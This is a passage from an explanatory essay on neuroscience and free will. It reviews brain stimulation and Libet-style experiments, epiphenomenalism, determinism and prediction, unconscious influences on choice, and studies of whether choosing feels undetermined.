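Such urges seem to be rare. Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 452 stimulations in 38 patients and found only two that caused an urge without a movement. They used at most 7 milliamps, whereas Fried and colleagues used up to 10, and the electrodes were in different places, but the contrast is still a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from four patients.

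Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, reported a sharper contrast between intending and moving in seven patients whose brains they stimulated during awake surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left inferior parietal lobe made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although their muscles had not become active. Stimulating the premotor cortex moved patients' mouths and limbs, yet they firmly denied having moved.

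Another group found a similar gap in awareness. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients performed a hand movement while surgeons stimulated either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch. Stimulation at either site interrupted the movement, but patients noticed the interruption only when surgeons stimulated the touch area.

The urges may not all be alike. According to a Discover article, Fried's patients felt irrepressible urges that seemed to go beyond their own will, unlike the desires of Desmurget's patients. *Free will debates* raises the question of whether patients can distinguish an intention caused by a current from one of their own, which Desmurget and colleagues did not test. If patients can, the current may be producing something that only resembles an ordinary intention.

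### What the current shows about the order of causes

These experiments show that brain activity can cause a conscious urge. They also count against the view that people always infer an intention from what they have just done, since patients reported wanting to move when they had not moved. Bonicalzi and Haggard make a similar point about the sense of agency.

Stimulation experiments do not show whether the urge to move helps cause the movement. The brain activity might cause the urge, which then helps cause the movement, or it might cause both separately. Fried and colleagues found that the urge and the movement sometimes involved different parts of the body. This favours separate effects at some sites, because an urge to move the hand is unlikely to have made the elbow bend. But a stronger current also reaches more tissue, so it may have set off a movement unrelated to the original urge.

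The patients made movements that they denied making, which shows that a movement can happen without a conscious intention. This is weak evidence that intentions never cause movements, because intentions could still cause other movements.

### Does an earlier cause or a brain cause leave the intention with nothing to do?

An intention can cause a movement even if unconscious brain activity caused the intention, just as the tenth domino in a row knocks over the eleventh after the ninth knocks over the tenth. One argument for epiphenomenalism is that the brain activity caused the movement and the intention did not, because the brain activity caused the intention. By that reasoning, the brain activity at the start of the RP didn't cause the movement either, because it has its own causes, including the experimenter's instructions. The sceptic needs to show that the intention lies off the causal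 path to the movement, as a falling barometer lies off the path to a storm, and evidence that something preceded the intention cannot show this.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a more difficult argument, which does not depend on timing. Suppose the state of Ruth's neurons is enough to make her get up and open the window. Her intention then seems to play no part in causing the movement, unless two separate causes each produced it, which is hard to believe.

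The simplest reply is that her intention *is* the state of her neurons. The heat of a stove and the motion of its molecules don't compete to boil the water, because they are the same thing. On this view, discovering which neurons produce the action shows how the intention works.

Some philosophers reject this identity, because two people could share an intention while their neurons were doing different things. They can reply to Kim with Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that is trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet colour is enough to make the pigeon peck, but its redness better explains the peck, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, Ruth would still have got up if a few of her neurons had fired differently, but not if she had intended to stay in her chair. Kim's defenders answer that this shows which description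 best explains the movement, but that the neurons alone still cause it.

Libet's method also presents a problem for anyone who thinks that conscious experiences have no physical effects. When a student says where the spot was when she first wanted to move, her speech is a physical event. If her experience of wanting had no effect on what she said, her report would be poor evidence about that experience, and sceptics could not use W to show that it came late. They can avoid this problem by making a narrower claim, that the experience affects later reports but not the intended movement.

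An intention can also cause an outcome that the person does not control. In Bonicalzi and Haggard's example, Bill hides in a tree to shoot Joe. The thought of killing makes him so nervous that he trembles, falls out of the tree and shoots Joe by accident. Bill's wish caused the death, but he did not shoot Joe intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and they have found it hard to define the right kind of chain without just ruling out cases like Bill's. Proving that intentions have effects would therefore refute epiphenomenalism but would not establish that people control what they do.

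### Plans that change what people do later

Mele's evidence that intentions have effects comes from research on implementation intentions rather than from EEG experiments. Implementation intentions, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies, are plans to do a specific thing in a specific situation, such as "when I have finished breakfast on Monday, I will go for a run". Researchers typically take people who share a goal, ask a random half of them to make such a plan, and later find out who has acted.

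In 1997 Sheina Orbell and colleagues asked some women to write down when and where they would examine their breasts for lumps during the coming month. Among women who strongly intended to do the examination, all of those who had written a plan later reported doing it, compared with 53% of those who had not. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65, which is medium to large. If the outcomes follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

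Mele argues that the best explanation of these differences is that people's conscious plans, or the brain states that go with them, helped to cause what they did. Because people were randomly assigned to make a plan or not, a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. This is evidence against the form of epiphenomenalism that Mele attributes to Wegner.

It is less clear that the plans had to be conscious. The women without a written plan also consciously intended to examine themselves, so the experiment compared a specific conscious intention with a vague one. Gollwitzer thinks that the plans work by letting the situation trigger the action. Once someone has planned to run after breakfast, finishing breakfast prompts the run almost automatically, with little need for a new decision. The findings therefore support the view that distal intentions influence action,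 but they provide little evidence about whether the proximal intentions that Libet timed do too.

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the brain state behind the plan caused the action, and would have done so without being conscious. Experiments that randomly assign people to make a plan cannot test this claim, because everyone who makes the plan is aware of making it.

To separate the effect of a plan from the effect of being aware of it, experimenters would have to give some people the same plan without their awareness. One group would consciously plan to press a key whenever a certain word appeared. A second would learn the same link between word and key from material shown too briefly to see, and a third would learn no link. If the unconscious plan changed behaviour as much as the conscious one, awareness would have added nothing. But a stimulus too weak to see also tends to produce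 weaker brain activity, so a smaller effect from the unconscious plan might reflect a weaker plan and not the lack of awareness. The experimenters would therefore need to match the two plans on an easy test, for example by choosing conditions in which both speeded up the key press equally.

Experimenters could then make the plan a bad one, perhaps by announcing that the key now cost money. If only people whose plan was conscious could drop it, the sceptic would have to explain what the unconscious state lacked. The sceptic could still attribute the difference to the extra brain processes that make a plan conscious, and say that the experience itself did nothing. No version of the experiment could rule that out, because the experience and those processes would always occur together.

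## Do the findings bear on determinism and free will?

Even if an experiment proved that conscious intentions cause movements, it would leave open whether anything else could have happened, given the state of the world beforehand. Libet treated these as one question in his 1999 essay, writing that if natural laws fully determined our acts, the feeling of exerting one's will would be a by-product with no causal power. That doesn't follow, because a determined intention can still cause an action.

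### Prediction and determinism

Determinism concerns the complete state of the world and exact laws of nature, whereas an experimenter records part of one brain for a few seconds. *Libet-Style Experiments, Neuroscience, and Libertarian Free Will* (Fischborn, 2016) sets out a further objection from the compatibilist philosopher Eddy Nahmias, that determinism applies to closed systems, which nothing outside can affect, and a brain is not one. Even a perfect record of someone's brain might not settle what they do a minute later, because a knock at the door could change it. Determinism could still be true of the world that contains both the person and the visitor.

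Whether a process can be predicted is not a reliable sign of whether it is determined. Computer programs usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number called a seed, which determines the whole series. Yet someone who doesn't know the seed can correctly guess whether the next number will be odd or even only about half the time. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but a physicist can predict that almost exactly half of a visible lump will have decayed after one half-life.

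The accuracies of 55–60% in the brain-imaging studies are compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. A determinist can say that the scanner detects only a few of the causes of a choice, while an indeterminist can say that the earlier activity makes one choice more likely without determining it. Even perfect accuracy would not show which view is right. If a classifier were right on all 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be one in a hundred, because a classifier with that failure rate would get all 300 right about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

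Finding brain activity before a choice doesn't help decide between determinism and libertarianism, because both sides expect it. Libertarians accept that if Ruth spends a minute wondering whether to take a new job, her neurons are active throughout, and her memories and wishes affect what she decides. They claim only that, in at least some such cases, everything that happened beforehand left more than one choice possible.

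### Noise is not evidence of chance

The stochastic accumulator model does not refute determinism, even though random noise helps determine when its signal crosses the threshold. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out, which could include thousands of ordinary causes. If a simulation of the model gets its random numbers from a formula, running it again with the same seed will reproduce every "spontaneous" movement exactly.

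Very simple deterministic rules can also produce behaviour that looks random. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

In some chaotic sequences, each number determines the next, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average. An error of one part in a million grows about a millionfold in 20 steps (2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000), making the prediction useless. The philosopher Adina Roskies has used this kind of chaos to argue that a brain could look indeterministic to neuroscientists even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

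In *"Local determination", even if we could find it* (2016), Roskies and Nahmias argue that unexplained variation in one network of neurons might come from chance or from another network that neuroscientists are not recording. Recording more networks raises the same question about those still unrecorded. They conclude that only physics could establish universal determinism, because only physics covers the whole universe.

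### Could neuroscience show that choices are determined?

Fischborn thinks this conclusion underestimates the threat to libertarians. They object to determinism because it would leave people with no alternatives, and a much narrower discovery could do the same. His example is a law that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in a person's brain, that person will decide to push a given button. He calls this a statement of local determination, which covers one kind of choice rather than the whole universe.

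Such a law would affect libertarian accounts of free will differently. For Roderick Chisholm, people act freely only if they could have *chosen* otherwise. If the law is true, nobody with pattern B could have chosen not to push the button, so the push was not free. Robert Kane requires alternatives only for what he calls self-forming actions, the occasional difficult choices through which people shape their own characters. Later actions can be free even if that character determines them. For Kane, the law would show only that pushing the button was not a self-forming action. Fischborn therefore also considers the general thesis that a brain event of this kind precedes every choice. If that were true, nobody would be free in either philosopher's sense.

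None of the experiments has established even the first kind of law, which would require every occurrence of the pattern to lead to the choice. Libet's method could show only that an RP precedes movements. In the left-or-right study by Soon and co-workers, the patterns that favoured one button preceded a press of the other about four times in ten, so no such law holds for those patterns.

Fischborn suggests that researchers could look for better candidates by inducing a pattern and checking whether the choice always follows, or by predicting a choice in real time and asking the person to do the opposite. Some real-time prediction already exists. One group predicted which hand people would raise half a second before a signal to move, with more than 68% accuracy. In a study by Salvaris and Haggard, a program predicted whether people would follow an instruction about 75% of the time when they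 were free to disobey and 82% when they had to obey. Salvaris and Haggard suggested that free actions were less predictable because people could have done otherwise. A determinist could reply that free choices depend on more causes than the program could detect.

Roskies and Nahmias object that Fischborn gives no argument for why local determination would threaten free will. The best-known argument for incompatibilism, the Consequence Argument, starts from the premise that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If these together guarantee what a person does today, that person seems to have no choice about that either. The argument is much weaker if the determining events happened only a few moments ago, because people often had some say in those. A volunteer who agreed to press a button helped to bring about the brain activity that preceded the press.

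They also argue that a decision can be irrevocable and still free. A driver who speeds up at a yellow light soon reaches a point where she can no longer stop, but she freely decided to go through. This reply would not satisfy Chisholm, who would want to know whether she could have chosen otherwise when she decided.

Their third objection is that neuroscience is unlikely to find such laws for real decisions. A neuron has about 10,000 connections, and different brains can make the same decision in different ways. Researchers might find a strict regularity in a few neurons, but those neurons would not amount to a decision. The exact state of a network large enough to make one will probably never occur again, so researchers will have no repeated cases to generalise from. Some thinking may also depend on things outside the brain, such as the notes on a writer's screen.

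In his reply, *Neuroscience and the possibility of locally determined choices*, Fischborn (2017) accepts that such laws are unlikely, but claims that if one is true, neuroscience is the science that could show it. He compares this to saying that physics, unlike sociology, could show that time travel is possible, if it is. He adds that he was not arguing for incompatibilism. Neuroscience could undermine free will if free will requires that earlier brain activity leaves some choices undetermined.

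This makes the dispute much narrower than it first appears. Fischborn is right that some libertarian theories make claims about brains that could turn out to be false, and it would be a mistake to protect them by insisting that determinism is a matter for physics. Researchers may not need to find strict laws to challenge these theories. If they could predict people's most difficult life choices 999 times out of 1,000 from brain activity an hour earlier, Kane's theory would be hard to defend, though not refuted. But predicting button presses with 60% accuracy gives no reason to expect such a result.

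*Why Libet-Style Experiments Cannot Refute All Forms of Libertarianism* argues that some libertarians confine free will to certain decisions and exclude choices between equally good options, such as when to press a button. Recording more button presses cannot test their view, because they already agree that those choices are not exercises of free will.

### What different accounts of free will require

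Experimental findings threaten free will only if they show that people lack something it requires, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. The table lists four common answers.

| What free will is said to require | What finding would threaten it |
|---|---|
| A conscious intention starts the action | The brain commits itself before the person consciously intends anything, including in choices that matter |
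| The person could have chosen otherwise with everything beforehand exactly the same | Some earlier brain event always leads to the same choice |
| The person can recognise reasons and act on them | People go on acting against their own reasons even when they know what is influencing them |
| The person is the ultimate source of the action | None needed, because the main argument against this is philosophical |

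Libet's results bear most directly on the first requirement. Libet gave up that requirement and kept a weaker one, that people can consciously veto an action the brain has started. Mele argues that the experiments have not shown that anyone lacks conscious control, and he takes no side on whether free will is compatible with determinism. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine compares generalising from the decisions Libet studied to all decisions with looking at how people in MAGA hats voted in 2016 and concluding that every American voter chose Trump.

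Wegner's theory also threatens this requirement, whether or not determinism is true. In *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, Balaguer (2019) defines a kind of freedom that a person has only if some of her decisions are undetermined and also play a suitable causal role in what she does. Evidence against either condition would be enough to show that she lacks this freedom.

Daniel Dennett rejected the idea behind the first requirement, that the conscious self takes charge at a single moment. He argued that deciding is spread out over time and across the brain, and that people who identify themselves only with a conscious instant will find that something else has made their decisions. Roskies and Nahmias object more specifically to Libet's method. His students reported when they became aware of an intention or wish, and because that awareness depends on the intention or wish already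 existing, it is not surprising that the awareness comes later.

Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues (2022), in *Free will without consciousness?*, distinguish several things a person could be conscious of when making a decision: the factors that influence it, its outcome, how the factors affected the outcome, and the fact that she is deciding. They think requiring awareness of every factor would be excessive, since each has earlier causes of its own. Knowing what one has decided seems more important, because it is arguably necessary for changing one's mind. They doubt that free will requires people to be conscious of *consciously* deciding, because people rarely think about their decisions in that way, even when they consider them free.

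The second requirement has a stricter and a looser reading. On the stricter reading, which libertarians such as Chisholm hold, the person could have chosen differently with everything beforehand exactly the same. Nahmias thinks people don't ordinarily mean this. In the 3:16 AM interview *Questioning willusionism*, he argues that when we say a falling leaf could have landed somewhere else, we mean that it would have if the wind had been a little stronger. On the looser reading, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so given a different reason or wish. This reading is compatible with determinism.

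The red-light experiment is good evidence that people can do otherwise in this looser sense, because volunteers could still hold back after their RP had begun if the light changed early enough. It is not evidence for the stricter sense, because the light made the circumstances different. To test the stricter sense directly, experimenters would have to return the whole world to its earlier state and let the volunteer choose again.

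### Influences that people do not notice

The third requirement is the easiest to test with ordinary psychological experiments. Mudrik and colleagues ask readers to imagine changing their minds in the polling booth, voting for a different candidate, and then learning that the shape of the candidates' faces or the position of the names on the ballot partly explains their choice. The vote then seems less free, regardless of whether such influences are deterministic.

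Mudrik and colleagues conclude from about 60 studies that people are usually aware of the factor that influences them but not of its influence. Shoppers, for example, can see that a snack bar is in the middle of the display but not realise that this is why they picked it. Many of the original findings are in doubt. One well-known study found that judges granted parole more often early in the day or after a meal, which suggested that hunger affected their decisions. A later study found that prisoners with lawyers went first in each session, which may explain the pattern.

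Mudrik and colleagues set such doubts aside and ask what would follow if the effects were real. They answer that freedom comes in degrees. A judge influenced by a defendant's race may also respond to how dangerous the defendant is, so her decision is partly responsive to reasons. To refute free will in general, researchers would have to show that people can never respond to reasons or control what they do. Refuting it for a single decision would require less. An invisible stimulus would have to make people choose against their conscious preferences, in a choice that matters to them, and they would have to be unable to resist its influence even after learning about it.

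No study they review comes close to this. Invisible stimuli have their strongest effects on arbitrary choices, where people have no reason to prefer either option, and mostly small effects elsewhere. Learning about an influence can also help people counteract it, so this research may increase freedom as well as reveal its limits. But a warning helps only if people notice the influence at the right moment and can resist it, and how far they can do so is still unclear.

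Reasons also operate over much longer periods than a laboratory trial. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, defend the ancient Stoic idea that people become free gradually, by practising how they respond to their impulses. On this view, freedom is compatible with determinism, and some people have more of it than others. The timing of a single button press would not count against this view, but evidence that practice never changes how people respond to their impulses would.

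### Sceptics who do not need Libet

Some of the best-known sceptics rely on the fourth requirement. In Galen Strawson's version of the argument, people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be truly responsible for their actions they must be responsible for the way they are. They would have to have chosen their character, using an earlier character that they had also chosen, and so on without end. Nobody can do this, whatever the laws of nature are.

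Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion partly through stories about manipulation. Roskies and Nahmias describe a version in which someone who knows the state of a deterministic universe and all its laws alters a child at birth so that, thirty years later, he does exactly what she wants. If he is not responsible, the argument goes, neither is an ordinary person whom the past determined to do the same thing. Roskies and Nahmias point out that her plan works only if the whole universe is deterministic, because a few chance events could upset it. In a separate paper, Nahmias and Oisín Deery reply that the manipulated man is not the source of his act, because the manipulator predicts and explains his decision better than anything about him does. They hold that this is not true of an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom's collaborator Gregg Caruso also denies that people have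 the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame. He and Pereboom think that chance events in the brain would not help, because people would have no more control over those.

Robert Sapolsky's book *Determined* (2023) draws much more heavily on biology. He traces actions back to brain activity a moment earlier, then to hormones, childhood, genes and culture, and argues that nothing in this history leaves room for free will. He regards the dispute about Libet as largely beside the point, because he wants to know where a person's intention came from. The evidence for these influences doesn't itself establish determinism, since a difficult childhood can make violence more likely without guaranteeing it. Sapolsky therefore still needs the philosophical premise that a person who did not create the causes of her intention cannot be responsible for it. Wittmann and colleagues reject that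 premise. They think people whose desires have earlier causes can still do what they want and, to some extent, shape what they want.

Sam Harris cites Libet's experiment in *Free Will* (2012), but his argument does not depend on it. He says that thoughts and intentions just appear in the mind, and that people no more choose their next thought than they choose what someone else will say next. His argument would apply even if the brain activity and the intention occurred at the same instant.

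These arguments would be just as strong if the RP were only averaged noise. Libertarians cannot answer them by pointing to indeterminism alone. Potter and Mitchell (2025) argue that a free action can be both undetermined and under the agent's control. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on their paper, accepts that people have real causal powers but denies that indeterminism makes their use of those powers any more up to them.

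### Does choosing feel undetermined?

The research on the sense of agency has more force against another argument, which libertarians have used to support their view. When Ruth wonders whether to accept a job, it seems to her that she really could do either. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor argues that we should generally assume things are as they seem unless we have strong reasons to doubt it. If so, the feeling that our options are open is some evidence that our choices are undetermined. Libet made an argument of this kind when he appealed to the experience of choosing freely.

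Philosophers disagree about whether choices feel undetermined. John Searle reported sensing that he could do something else with all other conditions the same. John Stuart Mill thought that when people imagine having acted differently, they always imagine that something earlier was also different, such as a stronger desire or new knowledge.

In 2004 Nahmias, Morris and two co-workers had ordinary people recall or imagine a difficult choice and think, "I could have chosen otherwise." Most said they meant that they could have done so *only if* something had been different, as Mill had claimed. Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, objected that the study's question concerned past, difficult choices. Someone who says she could not have chosen differently may be expressing her commitment to that choice.

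They ran three online studies of their own. Participants first considered a simple choice and rated whether it felt as if they could take either option. Those who agreed then learned about determinism under the name "causal completeness" and had to pass a short test. Finally, they rated how far they agreed, from 1 (least) to 7 (most), that the feeling or judgement conflicted with causal completeness.

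| Choice | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined sledge ride, about to turn left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagined sledge ride in the past | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined donation to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Real donation to one of two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real donation to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| Real choice of two buttons, one with a bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
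| Same buttons, but about not knowing which had the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

Every average except the last is significantly above the midpoint. In the last row, participants correctly saw no conflict between determinism and not knowing something, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever the researchers put to them.

The wording of the questions may still have raised the scores. In the donation and button studies, participants rated whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently" if causal completeness were true. The training had just taught them that, on this view, earlier events meant a decision *had* to happen. Their agreement may reflect what they had learned about determinism more than how the choice had felt. Participants in the sledge study answered a more direct question about whether the feeling was mistaken, and their average score for a choice about to happen was the lowest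 of the six. The results therefore support the claim that many people see a conflict when someone explains determinism to them, but they are weaker evidence that indeterminism is part of the feeling itself.

Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, conclude that the limited evidence is mixed, and describe how compatibilists might explain the reports of conflict. Terry Horgan distinguishes between not experiencing a choice as determined and experiencing it as *not* determined. A person can tell by introspection that she does not feel her past pushing her towards one option. She may easily conclude that nothing is pushing her, but that is a further claim. Horgan's point resembles Spinoza's suggestion that people think they are free because they know what they do but not what causes it. *Thinking reasonably about indeterministic choice beliefs* (2022) argues that such explanations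 from introspection fail, and that the explanation should be sought in people's reasoning about choice.

Deery's own explanation starts from planning. To decide about the job, Ruth has to imagine what would follow from accepting and what would follow from refusing. While she does this, she treats her choice as something she can set either way and ignores whatever might be causing it. When an experimenter asks her to think of the same choice as the result of a long chain of causes, the two ways of thinking seem to clash, but they can both describe the same choice without contradiction.

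### How much can the feeling prove?

Even if choosing does feel undetermined, the feeling is evidence only if it would be less likely to occur in someone whose choices were determined. Let $F$ be the feeling, $U$ the hypothesis that the choice is undetermined and $D$ the hypothesis that it is determined. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid F)}{P(D \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(F \mid D)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(D)}$$

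The last fraction compares how likely the two hypotheses seemed before considering the feeling. If 90% of undetermined choices and 90% of determined ones would feel open, the middle fraction is 1, so the feeling should not change anyone's mind.

If people partly infer after acting that they brought something about (postdiction), their memory of having been in control is poor evidence about what caused the act. That weakens O'Connor's argument where it relies on looking back at a choice. It has much less bearing on the feeling Ruth has *before* she decides, which cannot have been shaped by what she did afterwards.

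The experiment in which magnetic pulses influenced which finger people chose is more relevant to that earlier feeling, because people apparently could not detect a cause that was affecting their choice as they made it. The pulses only shifted the odds, so the experiment does not prove that a fully determined choice would feel the same. But if people can't feel an influence as direct as a pulse to the motor cortex, there is little reason to think they could feel the absence of all determining causes, as the libertarian argument requires.

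Libertarians can reply that vision is still useful even though it produces illusions. But people can check what they see, for example by measuring two lines to find out whether they are the same length. Nobody has an independent way to check whether a choice was undetermined, so there are no confirmed cases of the feeling being right to outweigh the cases where it misses a cause.

The philosopher Capes argues that the feeling would not support the libertarian account of free will even if it were accurate. It might show that our choices are undetermined, but not that free will requires them to be. Similarly, the fact that Ruth has made all her choices on Earth doesn't show that she would lose her free will on the Moon.

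These points do not support determinism. If the feeling of choosing freely is equally likely whether or not our choices are determined, setting it aside as evidence does not change the odds between the two hypotheses. Libet asked why we should not believe in undetermined free will, which fits how choosing feels, as long as no contradictory evidence has appeared. A determinist who thinks that determined choices would feel the same can ask the same question about determinism.
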